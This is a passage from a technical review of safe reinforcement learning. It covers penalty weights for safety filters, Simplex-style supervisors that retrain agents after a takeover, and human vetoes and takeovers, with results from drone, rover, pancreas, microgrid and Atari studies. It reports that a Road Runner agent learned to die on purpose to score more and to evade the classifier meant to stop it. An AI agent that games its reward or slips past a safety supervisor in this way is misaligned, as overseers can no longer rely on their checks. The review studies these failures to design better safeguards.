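Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested how much the penalty's size matters. They used PPO to train agents to fly a simulated Crazyflie 2.0, a small four-rotor drone, along a three-dimensional figure of eight in five seconds. The agent sets the four rotor thrusts 50 times a second and earns up to 1 per step for staying close to the path, so the maximum return is 250. The permitted area is 5% smaller than the path, so following the path exactly would break the safety limits.

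Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained eight groups of five agents, using a different random seed for each agent in a group. Four groups trained behind a predictive filter and received a penalty equal to the squared correction multiplied by a weight α, which ranged from 0.1 to 100 across the groups. Their episodes started only from states in which the filter could find a safe plan. The other four groups trained without the filter and received a constant penalty β, from 0 to 1, on each step that violated a limit. The researchers then flew every agent from the same 100 starting points, with and without the filter. The returns in the table exclude all penalties, and the last column shows how abruptly the commands change when the filter is on.

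| Training | Return with filter | Return without filter | Rate of change of commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter, β = 0 | 200 | 222 | 16.4 |
| No filter, β = 0.01 | 208 | 229 | 10.0 |
| No filter, β = 0.1 | 210 | 222 | 4.7 |
| No filter, β = 1 | 199 | 207 | 3.2 |
| Filter, α = 0.1 | 213 | 11 | 9.4 |
| Filter, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 7.5 |
| Filter, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 3.8 |
| Filter, α = 100 | 202 | 202 | 3.0 |

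A weight of 1 gave the best return with the filter on, but the results for each setting vary by about 14, so there is little reason to prefer 1 to 0.1 or 10. Any weight in this hundredfold range works for this task, provided the filter stays on.

The penalty weight matters far more once the filter is off. At weights of 0.1 and 1, the return falls to 11 and 31, so these agents had come to depend on corrections that were barely penalised. At a weight of 10, the average return is the same with and without the filter, although it varies by 50 when the filter is off. All groups still broke the limits when flying without the filter, so an equal return doesn't mean the agent has become safe. The agents trained without a filter score higher when flying without one because they can follow the forbidden outer edge of the path.

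A higher penalty weight also gave smoother flight. An agent that keeps pushing against a limit makes the filter intervene repeatedly, so the commands jump back and forth. At a weight of 10, the commands changed less than half as fast as at a weight of 0.1, and the return was nearly the same.

The two halves of the table differ in the filter, the starting states and the type of penalty, so comparing them cannot isolate the penalty's effect. The trend within each half is better evidence about how large the penalty should be.

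Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues also flew a real drone in a simpler figure of eight, five times per setting. Penalty weights of 0.1, 1 and 10 gave returns of 314, 316 and 306, out of a maximum of 375. The heaviest penalty again gave the smoothest commands of the three, with a slightly lower return.

### What very large penalties do

With exact learning, every correction weight in the drone experiment should lead to the same best policy, so the lower return at a weight of 100 probably comes from the learning process.

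Random exploration is one likely cause. PPO draws its actions from a bell curve around a preferred value. If that value lies exactly on the safety limit and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.1, half of the proposed actions exceed the limit and the average squared correction is 0.005. The average penalty per step is then 0.005 at a weight of 1, but 0.5 at a weight of 100, which is half the drone's maximum reward per step. The agent does better by staying well inside the limit, even where the best route runs along it.

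Approximating the values can also make the agent too cautious. In the rover's task, the true value of an action may drop from −1,000 to −20,000 where the supervisor begins to block. A neural network tends to smooth out this drop, which lowers its estimates for nearby safe actions. The penalty can also dominate the network's updates, because critics usually train on squared errors, so an error of 20,000 counts as much as 40,000 errors of 100. Massiani and colleagues note that their proof no longer applies once a network approximates the values, and they recommend the smallest penalty that is large enough.

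Clipping rewards to a fixed range, a common way to stabilise training, can encourage the agent to get blocked. If a designer clipped the rover's rewards to between −1 and 1, every ordinary step would earn −1 and so would a block. With a discount factor of 0.99, the straight run from the corner would be worth about −59 and an immediate block −1, so the agent would learn to get blocked as soon as possible. Dividing all rewards by the same number avoids this because it preserves their proportions.

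Large penalties also slow learning when no supervisor prevents the harm. Nangue Tasse and colleagues varied the penalty for entering lava in a grid world from 0 to 5 and found that agents took longer to learn when the penalty was larger. Without the filter, the drone agents failed to learn the task when the violation penalty exceeded 1. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with agents that are penalised 1 or 1,000 for each step outside the safe set. On a quadrotor task, those agents start from a policy that can already follow the path, because they might otherwise explore poorly at first.

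### Adjusting the weight during training

A designer who can't calculate the right size can let training search for it. The usual tool is a Lagrange multiplier, a price λ that rises while the agent breaks a constraint and falls when it has room to spare. For blocks, the designer sets a target share of blocked steps, d. After each batch of experience with an actual share of b, the algorithm updates

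λ ← max(0, λ + η(b − d))

With a target of 1%, a step size η of 1 and blocks on 20% of steps, λ rises by 0.19 per update and reaches 1.9 after ten. It can fall by at most 0.01 per update, so returning to zero takes at least 190 updates even if the blocks stop. With a target of zero, λ can never fall. A strict target therefore tends to keep the penalty at the highest level that the agent's early mistakes produced.

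A looser target that permits some unsafe actions has a different problem, because there may be no fixed penalty that makes the agent take them at the permitted rate. Massiani and colleagues describe a task with one safe action and one rewarding but unsafe action, which the agent may choose at most 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the unsafe action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, both actions have the same value, so any mixture is optimal, including mixtures that break the limit. An adjusted penalty may swing back and forth around 10.

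Phan and colleagues note that reward constrained policy optimization, which adjusts penalty weights during training, converges but does not keep the agent safe while it learns. This matters less when a supervisor keeps the agent safe. Constrained algorithms can also struggle to learn the task. For example, constrained policy optimization did not converge on the drone's figure of eight.

Two other methods calculate the penalty from what the agent has observed. Thomas and colleagues recompute C after every episode by putting the lowest and highest rewards seen so far into their formula, with H set to 10 steps. Nangue Tasse and colleagues' algorithm tracks the lowest and highest value estimates, V_min and V_max, and gives unsafe states a reward of V_min − V_max or the lowest reward seen, whichever is lower. It needs no estimate of the delay before harm.

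Both methods penalise harm, but the second could also set the penalty for a block that ends the episode, since it measures what the agent might gain by stopping early. The penalty would start small and grow as the agent discovered how good or bad the task could be. It can't shrink, because the algorithm permanently keeps its most extreme estimates. If the network briefly overestimates a state early in training, the penalty stays too large until training ends.

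## When is the agent retrained, and on which samples?

A block penalty does not affect the agent until the learning algorithm uses it in an update. Some systems update the agent after every time step, while others wait until the backup controller takes over or until they have collected thousands of new samples. The timing matters most for an agent already in service, because each update changes a controller that people rely on.

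### The Neural Simplex Architecture

Phan and colleagues' Neural Simplex Architecture builds on the Simplex architecture, a 1990s design in which a simple verified controller can take over from a better-performing but unverified one. After a takeover, the original design leaves the unverified controller disabled until someone re-enables it by hand, and does not correct its fault. The Neural Simplex Architecture retrains the agent after a takeover and then returns control to it automatically. It consists of the agent (the "neural controller"), the supervisor (the "decision module"), the backup controller, and an adaptation module that collects samples and retrains the agent.

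If the system behaves predictably, the supervisor can simulate each proposed action for one time step, as in the rover example. Otherwise, the supervisor can compute every state the system might reach in one step and check them all. A test that needs less computation shrinks the recoverable set by the greatest distance the system can move in one step, and the backup controller takes over whenever the state is outside the smaller set. This test does not take the proposed action into account, so it also blocks harmless actions.

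The whole procedure runs as follows at every time step, with the settings that worked best for Phan and colleagues:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. If the agent is in control and its proposal is unrecoverable, the backup controller takes over. If the backup controller is in control and the hand-back condition holds, the agent takes over.
3. The controller now in control acts on the system.
4. The adaptation module adds a tuple for the agent's proposal to the replay pool. If the backup controller acted, the module adds random noise to the proposal and simulates one step to find out what it would have done. The reward is the block penalty if the action is unrecoverable, and the ordinary task reward otherwise.
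5. If the backup controller is in control, the learning algorithm updates the agent once from the pool.

In symbols, with θ for the network's weights and RL for one step of the learning algorithm, the last line reads:

θₜ = RL(θₜ₋₁, pool) if the backup controller is in control, and θₜ = θₜ₋₁ otherwise

The agent never changes while it is driving. A block triggers the first update, because the backup controller takes over on the same step. The amount of training also depends on the number of mistakes, so an agent that is rarely blocked almost stops learning, even if it could still get better at its task.

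### Choosing the samples

Running the agent in shadow mode, as in step 4, shows what it would do while the backup controller acts. If the rover has stopped in front of a wall and the agent still proposes to accelerate towards it, the simulation yields another penalised example without any risk. One takeover can produce many such examples near the edge of the recoverable set, where the agent's mistakes matter most.

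These samples are disconnected because each proposed action is simulated for only a single step, while the real system follows the backup controller. Phan and colleagues chose DDPG partly because an off-policy algorithm can learn from such samples.

Phan and colleagues also tried different ways of filling the pool, though they give no figures for the separate effects:

- Starting with the pool from the original training made learning more stable than starting with an empty one. It also let retraining begin at once, without waiting for enough new samples.
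- Adding noise to the agent's proposals in shadow mode increased the benefit of retraining. The noise never reaches the real system, so this exploration costs no performance.
- Collecting samples at every step worked better than collecting them only while the backup controller was in control. Phan and colleagues credit the greater variety of samples.

The rover study suggests how much the pool can change depending on whether samples are collected at every step or only while the backup controller is in control. The pool holds one million samples. The backup controller was in control for about 71,000 steps, so collecting only during those steps would have replaced 7% of the pool. The rover made 10,000 runs, and if these were about as long as its test runs, collecting at every step added around 1.5 million samples, enough to replace the whole pool.

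### Handing control back

If control returned to the agent as soon as its next action was acceptable, the two controllers could alternate rapidly, so Phan and colleagues use stricter conditions for returning control.

For the pancreas and the pendulum, the supervisor simulates the next 10 steps with the agent in control and hands control back only if it would block none of the agent's proposals. The simulation uses the retrained agent, so the backup controller stays in control as long as the agent repeats its mistake in the simulation.

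The rover's condition depends only on its surroundings. The rover must be at least 0.81 m from every detected obstacle, which is the 0.41 m it needs at top speed plus the 0.4 m it can cover in five steps. The supervisor then will not need to intervene for at least four steps, even if the agent drives straight at the nearest obstacle. In the earlier example, full braking stops the rover about 0.25 m from the wall, so the backup controller still has to move it away. The controller turns the rover to a randomly chosen safe heading and drives until there is enough room.

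Neither condition affects safety, because the supervisor keeps checking every proposal after the agent regains control. Phan and colleagues also found that the exact number of steps or amount of clearance made little difference.

A system can avoid rapid switching and still never finish its task, because the agent could undo progress before each takeover and the backup controller could restore only part of it. *Reversible Simplex Supervision with Post-Action Debt Accounting for Goal-Reaching RL* (Heydari Shahna, Kim and Mattila, 2026) addresses this for a supervisor that detects a bad action only after it has taken effect. The method uses a number that measures how far the system is from completing its task. Before the agent may return, the backup controller must reduce this number by more than one bad action can increase it.

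Suppose the number is 10 at the first takeover, a bad action adds at most 0.5, and the backup controller must remove 0.7. The number is then at least 0.2 lower at each takeover than at the one before, so there can be no more than 50 rounds. In 20 simulated runs with this rule, the robot always reached its goal, compared with 18 of 20 without it, but this difference is too small to be strong evidence that the rule helps. On a real 6,000 kg robot, the backup controller took over in eight of the 24 trials and met the condition for handing control back every time.

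Heydari Shahna and colleagues do not retrain their agent. Their proof uses a bound on the damage that one fixed policy can do, so they would have to recalculate it after every update. This weakens one attraction of the Simplex design, which is the hope that the safety argument will cover only the supervisor and the backup controller, so that engineers can retrain or replace the agent without repeating the argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) describes this hope but warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems makes the safety argument depend on the agent. The Neural Simplex Architecture keeps the argument independent of the agent in principle, because its takeover test works for any proposed action, whichever version of the agent produced it.

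### The rover study

Phan and colleagues first trained the rover's agent for 5 million steps, then ran it under supervision from 10,000 random starting positions in the same field of 12 obstacles. The supervisor intervened in 456 runs. The backup controller was in control for 70,974 steps in total, and the agent received one update for each. That averages about 156 steps, or 16 seconds, per run with an intervention. A full stop takes only half a second, so the backup controller must have spent most of this time steering the rover to open space.

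To measure progress, Phan and colleagues tested several versions of the agent without a supervisor, each from the same 1,000 starting positions. A run ended when the rover reached the target, when the agent proposed an unrecoverable action, or after 500 steps. They also continued the original training to see whether more of it would have worked equally well.

| Version of the agent | Unrecoverable proposal | Out of time | Target reached | Average return |
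|---|---|---|---|---|
| After original training | 100 | 35 | 865 | −9,137 |
| 20,000 retraining updates | 79 | 49 | 872 | −9,969 |
| 50,000 retraining updates | 43 | 50 | 907 | −5,315 |
| 71,000 retraining updates | 8 | 22 | 970 | −684 |
| 71,000 more ordinary steps | 108 | 224 | 668 | −12,448 |
| 1 million more ordinary steps | 108 | 78 | 814 | −9,485 |
| 3 million more ordinary steps | 78 | 43 | 879 | −3,320 |

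The agent's safety improved at every stage of retraining, but its average return fell at 20,000 updates before it rose. The 21 runs that no longer ended in a block should have raised the average by about 420, but 14 more runs timed out, and a timeout can lower the return more than a block does. A rover that spends 500 steps 5 m from the target collects −50,500, while a block subtracts 20,000. As many runs timed out at 50,000 updates as at 20,000, but the return was much better, so the rovers had probably stayed closer to the target. A developer who watched only the return might have abandoned the retraining too early.

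Retraining for 71,000 updates improved the agent far more than 3 million further steps of ordinary training. Phan and colleagues attribute this to the samples. Ordinary training starts each run at a random position, whereas retraining concentrates on states near the boundary where the supervisor takes over and includes more proposed actions that are unrecoverable.

The advantage over ordinary training is smaller when measured in new samples than in updates. Ordinary training used 42 times as many updates but only about twice as many new samples, because the adaptation module also collected samples while the agent was driving. A machine in service would collect those samples during its normal work.

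Phan and colleagues retrained one agent and do not report repeating the study with other random seeds. The agent's performance could change a lot over a short stretch of training. For example, it dropped from 865 to 668 targets after 71,000 more ordinary steps. A lucky stopping point could therefore account for part of the final result, but it is unlikely to explain all of it, because unrecoverable proposals fell steadily from 100 to 79, 43 and 8.

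### The pancreas and pendulum studies

For the artificial pancreas, Phan and colleagues deliberately stopped the original training early, after 107,000 steps, which left a poor controller. In practice, a controller could also perform poorly if the patient's body differs from the model used in training. The agent then made 10,000 supervised runs. The supervisor intervened in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the rest.

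Before retraining, the agent made an unrecoverable proposal in all 1,000 test runs, and afterwards it made none. Its average return rose from 824 to 2,402, mainly because the runs lasted 500 steps instead of 217. The average reward per step rose only from 3.8 to 4.8, out of a possible 10.

Phan and colleagues report a total of 61 updates for the pancreas agent, but their rule requires at least one update for every run with a block, which makes at least 250. In the rover study, there were about 156 updates per such run. At that rate, the pancreas agent would have received around 39,000. The reported 61 may be a misprint or may count something else, so it is not evidence that a few dozen updates can repair a failing controller.

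The reward function for this task also has no separate term for a block, only penalties that become steeper as blood glucose moves away from its target. The general architecture includes a block penalty, but Phan and colleagues do not give its size for this task, so it is unclear how much the penalty contributed to the improvement.

They report the same kind of retraining in more detail for the inverted pendulum. An undertrained agent proposed an unrecoverable action in 976 of 1,000 tests. The supervisor intervened in only 28 of 2,000 supervised runs, which gave 4,477 updates. These were apparently enough for this simple task, since the retrained agent then passed every test. Because the original agent failed almost every time, most of the 28 runs with interventions were probably among the first few dozen.

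In all three studies, the controlled system was itself a simulation, so shadow mode predicted the result of each proposal with little or no error. A real rover on loose ground would not stop exactly where its model predicts, and the agent would learn from inaccurate predictions.

### Training on the backup controller's actions

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) combines the Neural Simplex Architecture with a takeover test that needs less computation. The agent controls the voltage from solar panels in a microgrid, a small power network that can run connected to the main grid or on its own. The voltage must stay within 3% of 480 volts, and the agent acts every 3.2 milliseconds.

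The supervisor uses a barrier certificate, a barrier function that proves the backup controller safe. The supervisor estimates the function's value one step ahead from its current value and rates of change, then subtracts the estimate's largest possible error. The backup controller takes over if the result is zero or less, or if the system could leave its normal operating range within the next step. Damare and colleagues tested this with a dummy controller that kept raising the voltage. The backup controller took over after 127.4 steps on average, and the voltage would have passed the limit after 130.2, so the supervisor is quite permissive.

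This test does not simulate the system, so shadow mode requires extra simulation. Damare and colleagues therefore compared shadow mode with training on the backup controller's actions and the states that followed. They found that "both methods produce comparable benefits" and preferred using the backup controller's actions because this needs no simulator. The 2019 advice, however, was to never use the backup controller's actions in training samples, because the pendulum agents trained only on replacement actions had failed every test.

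The two results are compatible, because Damare and colleagues added the blocked proposal to the pool with a reward of −1,000, alongside the backup controller's actions. Their agent had also already learned from penalised proposals, and they continued to use its old pool. The failing pendulum agents had never trained on a blocked proposal.

Phan and colleagues also worried that copying the backup controller would reduce the agent's performance. DDPG does not copy the actions it trains on, and the microgrid agent's performance did not decline after retraining. In the simplest network, the backup controller took 102 milliseconds to bring the voltage to its target. The agent took 67.5 milliseconds before retraining and 60.4 afterwards.

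Damare and colleagues provoked blocks by searching 100,000 starting states for small disturbances that would make the agent propose an unrecoverable action. They found eight, six and five such states for three versions of the network, and retrained the agent on each set in turn. Control returned to the agent when the barrier function looked likely to stay positive for another m steps. A larger m therefore meant more time under the backup controller and more updates.

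| m | Steps under the backup controller in the three networks | Result when the agent met the same states again |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 56, 42 and 40 | Some still caused violations in every network |
| 3 | 88, 78 and 70 | No violations |
| 4 | 128, 102 and 95 | No violations |

The hand-back condition thus also determines how much training the agent receives. When control was returned too early, the agent had received too few updates to correct its faults. On an ordinary laptop, retraining finished on average 0.285 milliseconds after the hand-back condition was met, less than a tenth of a control step.

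These tests used the same disturbed states as the retraining. They show that the agent stopped making known mistakes, but Damare and colleagues do not report whether a new search would have found others.

The small number of updates also weakens the comparison between the two kinds of sample. The original training used a million samples in batches of 200. If the pool still held all of them and the algorithm sampled at random, even the longest retraining, with 128 updates, would have drawn fewer than two new samples on average. Damare and colleagues do not give the pool's size. If it was that large, the two methods had to perform alike, because the samples that differed between them were hardly used in training. The improvement would then have come mostly from further training on old data.

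A supervisor that already simulates each proposal, as the rover's does, can supply shadow-mode samples with almost no extra computation. If there is no simulator, the backup controller's actions are a reasonable substitute, provided the blocked proposal is also added to the pool with its penalty.

### Updating after every step

Later successors to the Simplex design train the agent continuously. *Simplex-enabled Safe Continual Learning Machine* (2024) starts with an agent trained in simulation and continues training it on the real machine, while a verified backup controller protects the machine and corrects the agent. *Runtime Learning of Quadruped Robots in Wild Environments* (2025) applies a similar design to four-legged robots and adds the backup controller's actions to the agent's replay pool.

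*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) develops this approach further. Its learning algorithm updates the agent after every step, whichever controller is acting, and the tuple always contains the executed action. The system has no shadow mode and no block penalty.

The backup controller takes over when the state leaves an inner zone of the safe set, not when the agent proposes a bad action. In one task, the agent balances a pole on a cart that must stay within 1 m of the centre. The inner zone ends at 0.7 m, so the backup controller has time to respond before the cart reaches the limit. The agent regains control as soon as the cart returns to the inner zone, without the extra margin that Phan and colleagues require.

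With this arrangement, training on executed actions can work, although it failed on the pendulum in 2019. The system carries out the action that pushes the cart out of the inner zone, so the pool records its true consequences. The reward also falls whenever the cart and pole move away from their balanced position, so a bad action earns a bad reward immediately, without a simulator or penalty. However, the system must have enough room for the mistake to happen safely.

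Mao and colleagues keep the agent's own experience and the backup controller's experience in separate pools. The share of each training batch that comes from the backup controller's pool is

ρ₁V + ρ₂, up to a maximum of 1

V measures how close the system is to its safety limits. It is 0 at the centre and 1 at the edge of the largest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) that fits inside the limits. The designer chooses ρ₁ and ρ₂. The agent can therefore practise more on dangerous situations when it is close to one, even if they are rare.

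The settings differ greatly between experiments. For the cart and pole, ρ₁ is 10 and ρ₂ is 0.1, so the share rises from 10% at the centre to 100% once V reaches 0.09, less than a third of the way to the edge. For a simulated robot dog, ρ₁ is 0.01 and ρ₂ is 0.05, so the share stays between 5% and 6% whatever state the robot is in.

Mao and colleagues tested the two pools on the cart and pole when only 10% of the experience came from unusual conditions. After training, agents that used the weighted batches stayed safe in those conditions more reliably than agents that used a single pool. In another test, agents that also trained on the backup controller's actions learned faster and earned more reward than agents that trained only on their own experience.

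They also compared several systems on the simulated robot dog after 4,500 training runs on rough, partly icy ground. The Neural Simplex agent passed two waypoints and collided with an obstacle. Real-DRL passed all four in 45 seconds, and its backup controller alone took 56 seconds. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the training schedule, because the backup controllers also differed. Real-DRL's backup controller recalculates its model of the robot from current sensor readings, while the Neural Simplex version used a fixed model, and Mao and colleagues blame fixed models for failures on such ground. They report only one result for each system.

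### Batches and alternating phases

On-policy algorithms normally update after collecting a batch of experience, rather than after every step. PPO keeps the policy fixed while it collects a batch, updates the policy several times on that data, and then discards the batch. A rare block may therefore influence only one round of updates, whereas a replay pool can keep it for a million steps.

*FAITH* (2026) combines the two approaches. PPO trains the task policy on fresh experience, while the safety filter and its backup policy learn from a replay pool. The pool keeps old unsafe and near-unsafe samples, so the filter is less likely to forget dangers that the task policy no longer encounters as it improves. The task policy receives no safety penalty and adapts only to the filter's effect on its movements.

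Dey, Dasgupta and Dey (2023), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization*, give the blocked actions a training phase of their own. Their supervisor is a classifier that learns from the agent's past failures. Each round has three phases:

1. The agent collects experience with a fixed policy. When the classifier rejects an action, the algorithm stores it with a penalty in a separate list and the agent tries again.
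2. PPO updates the policy on the actions that reached the environment.
3. A second, auxiliary policy trains on both the executed and the blocked actions. The main policy then learns to imitate it in the states on the list, and to keep its existing behaviour in the others.

This keeps the blocked actions out of PPO's main update, so they cannot distort what the agent learns about its task. The last phase changes the policy mainly where the agent made mistakes. The method does not guarantee safety, because the classifier must be trained on examples of failures before it can predict them. If the agent runs out of attempts to find an acceptable action, it takes the one it first proposed.

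Dey and colleagues compared this method with ordinary PPO, penalised for each safety violation. The share of training runs that ended in a violation fell from 54% to 51% in a cart-and-pole task and from 85% to 83% in a similar pendulum task. It fell further in a moon-landing task, from 50% to 37% with a few distinct engine commands and from 42% to 24% with continuous control.

The ordinary PPO agents had no supervisor, so these results do not show whether the extra training phase or the blocking caused the improvement. In two of the four tasks, however, the classifier could block an action only if it was completely certain that the action was dangerous. One of these was the landing task with continuous control, where performance improved the most. The classifier must have blocked few actions in that task, so the extra training phase is the more likely cause.

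Retraining can also follow a change in the environment instead of individual blocked actions. *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee, 2026) uses a safety calculation that predicts whether all vehicles could still brake to a standstill without a collision. This calculation forms part of the reward during the driving agent's original training and filters its actions once it is in service. When the vehicles move to a road layout that the agent has not seen, the filter stays on while the agent trains further. This retraining caused no collisions in simulation.

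## What changes when the supervisor is a person?

A person can recognise danger without a formal model of the environment, but reacts slowly and is expensive to employ for long. Besides vetoing an action, a person can take over with a joystick or a steering wheel and show the agent what to do instead.

Vetoes and takeovers produce different data. A vetoed action never runs, so nobody observes what it would have done. People usually take over only after they see the agent going wrong, so the sensors have already recorded the results of its last actions.

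### Vetoing an action and storing the veto

*Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes a veto that works with any learning algorithm. In its example, an agent moves through a grid that contains lava pits worth −200 and a goal worth 1. If the agent proposes to step into a pit, the person sends no action to the environment. The agent receives its current state again, with a reward of −200 or lower, and proposes another action. The agent receives no signal that a person intervened, so the move appears to leave it in the same state and bring a large penalty.

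A blocked move leaves the agent in its current state s, so the move is worth r + γV(s), where r is the penalty and V(s) is the value of that state. Any r below the lowest ordinary reward makes the move worse than the best permitted action. The method needs an environment that can stay in the same state while a person reviews the agent's proposals. A rover travelling at 0.8 m/s keeps moving during that review, so a moving machine needs a replacement action.

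The system also stores each state-action pair the person blocks and blocks it automatically from then on. Once the agent has attempted every catastrophic action, the person can stop watching. This works only if the list of such pairs is finite. For larger environments, Abel and colleagues suggest training a classifier on the person's decisions and letting it take over once it does well on examples it wasn't trained on.

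Abel and colleagues also ask how much a person needs to know. Suppose the person's estimates of action values are wrong by at most β, and the person blocks every action that looks more than 2β worse than the best one. This rule never blocks the best action, and every action it allows is at most 4β worse. With β = 5, an action that is 20 worse can just pass if its estimate is 5 too high and the best action's estimate is 5 too low, because the gap then looks like 10. Abel and colleagues state the 4β limit for the agent's whole policy, but their proof covers only single actions. An agent that chose an action 4β worse than the best at every step could lose up to 4β/(1 − γ), which is 400β when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

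In their own test of catastrophe prevention, a program rather than a person enforced a speed limit on the paddle in a simple ball-catching game. After 400,000 actions, an agent without the program performed almost as well as the supervised one, but its total return over training was about five times worse.

### From a person to a classifier

Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried the scheme with real people on three Atari games. Saunders and Sastry did the blocking themselves. The procedure had three phases:

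1. For 4.5 hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game and blocked catastrophic actions. Each block gave the agent a penalty.
2. The researchers paused the game and trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions. They set its threshold low, so that it would rather block a harmless action than miss a catastrophe.
3. The classifier supervised the agent at normal speed for 12 to 24 hours.

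Atari games contain no real catastrophes, so Saunders and colleagues chose events to treat as catastrophes. In Pong, the paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it must not lose a life on the first level. A supervisor can prevent all of these at the last moment without being good at the game. Losing a point in Pong would be much harder to prevent, because the decisive error may have happened hundreds of frames earlier.

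Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each of the three games, Pong, Space Invaders and Road Runner. Supervised agents learned Pong and Space Invaders well without causing any. In Road Runner, supervision reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

Road Runner is harder partly because the agent can score more by dying. If it dies at the right moment, it repeats part of the first level, where it scores more easily than on the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait in the top right corner for the Coyote to kill it, which the classifier did not block. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting wrong labels among the 20,000 training frames. The retrained classifier cut the death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame.

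The Pong classifier also worked for agents it had not learned from. It blocked every catastrophe by agents with different networks and learning algorithms, and even by an agent that had previously been rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. One period of human work can therefore serve several agents, at least when the catastrophe is this simple.

### Penalties without blocking

Saunders and colleagues compared these agents with a baseline agent that they penalised for catastrophic actions. A person blocked those actions at the start, but afterwards the agent could carry them out and receive a large penalty. The penalty exceeded the best possible return by 46 in Pong and by 15,000 in Road Runner, so the agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe.

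The baseline agents caused far fewer catastrophes than unsupervised ones, but their catastrophe rate did not appear to fall towards zero in any of the games. The Space Invaders result is weaker evidence about penalties in general, because the algorithm clipped all rewards to −1 or 1, so the penalty could not outweigh the game's other rewards.

To find out why the Pong agent kept failing, Saunders and colleagues measured how often a supervised agent still attempted a catastrophe after mastering the game. They varied whether the agent kept learning and whether it sampled its actions from its policy or always took the most probable one. The table gives attempts per episode, with standard errors in brackets.

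| Choice of action | Still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.012 (0.004) | 0.003 (0.001) |
| Most probable | 0.079 (0.017) | 0 (0) |

Random choice cannot be the main cause, since removing it raised the rate of catastrophic actions while the agent was still learning. Switching off learning lowered the rate with or without random choice. Saunders and colleagues conclude that the agent was forgetting. Once it avoided the bottom of the screen, its new experience contained hardly any penalties from there, while updates from the rest of the game kept changing the same network. During this period, the probability that the agent would choose a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3, and it had to repeat the mistake to relearn that it was bad.

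The Pong agent used A3C, an on-policy algorithm, so it had no replay pool to preserve old penalties. Switching off learning does not reliably fix this, because the probability might be close to 0.3 when learning stops.

### The cost of human labour

Saunders and colleagues estimate the supervisor's working time as

C = t × ρ × N

The total time a person must spend is t × ρ × N, where t is the time they need per observation, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of catastrophes the classifier needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about 4.4 hours.

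The estimate is low because an agent early in training often attempts catastrophes. After 200,000 frames, the agent had learned to avoid them and ρ had risen to about 100,000. If the researchers had started with an agent at that stage, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days without a break.

The penalty can make examples scarce. In Space Invaders, the agent starts on the left. After a few penalties for shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely reached the other two. Saunders and colleagues estimated that they would have needed 70 hours to collect examples for all three. They avoided this by starting some episodes in the centre or on the right.

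Some dangers also appear only late in a game. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge it can fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that supervising it would take a year or more. At the Pong speed of 0.8 seconds per frame, a person would have to watch continuously for two and a half years.

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to reduce this burden with an agent that first learns to predict its environment and then plans with those predictions. A person supervised only the first 1,000 steps, after which a classifier took over. The table shows the number of catastrophes during training in two small grid worlds.

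| Agent | 4 × 4 grid | Island Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no supervisor | 162 | 188 |
| Ordinary, supervised | 54 | 157 |
| With planning, no supervisor | 49 | 100 |
| With planning, supervised | 7 | 22 |

In Island Navigation, the ordinary agent's classifier recognised 96% of the dangerous actions in its test set, and the planning agent's classifier recognised all of those in its own. The ordinary agent still caused 157 catastrophes, and the planning agent caused 22. The agents probably reached situations that the test sets did not cover, so a good test score after 1,000 steps is weak evidence that the classifier can replace the person.

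### Learning from the correction

A veto gives the agent a single label, while a takeover also gives it a demonstration. An agent that learns to imitate an expert from demonstrations collected in advance makes small errors, which lead it into situations the expert never visited, where it makes larger ones.

DAgger (dataset aggregation) addresses this by letting the agent act and asking the expert what to do in the states it reaches. The algorithm adds these answers to the training data, retrains the agent and repeats the process. *Physical AI* (2026) notes that labelling every state takes a lot of expert effort. ThriftyDAgger reduces this effort by requesting help only in states that look unfamiliar or risky.

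Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018), in *HG-DAgger*, point out that human experts face another problem because the original algorithm switches control between them and the agent at random. A driver whose steering works only some of the time experiences something like a delay, overcorrects and gives worse answers. In HG-DAgger, the human-gated version, the person takes over when they see danger and keeps control until the car is safe again.

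HG-DAgger starts from a set of demonstrations, adds the actions the person takes while recovering from the agent's mistakes, and retrains the agent on all of them. It does not add the mistakes themselves to the training data. It separately uses the timing of the takeovers to set a threshold for how uncertain the agent may be before engineers should consider a situation risky. In simulation, agents that started above this threshold had 12 times as many collisions per metre as those that started below it.

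Kelly and colleagues also tested the method on a real car that had to weave between simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger agent never collided or left the road. The DAgger agent collided once and left the road once, while an agent trained only on prior demonstrations collided once and left the road six times. The researchers consider these numbers too small to settle the comparison.

### Learning from the decision to take over

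If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, an agent that copies the driver learns to brake hard, when it should learn to avoid the situation. *RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses takeovers as the reward signal. The agent's last action before a takeover earns −1 and everything else earns 0, with no task reward. The corrective actions enter the replay pool as ordinary experience, and the agent is not trained to imitate them.

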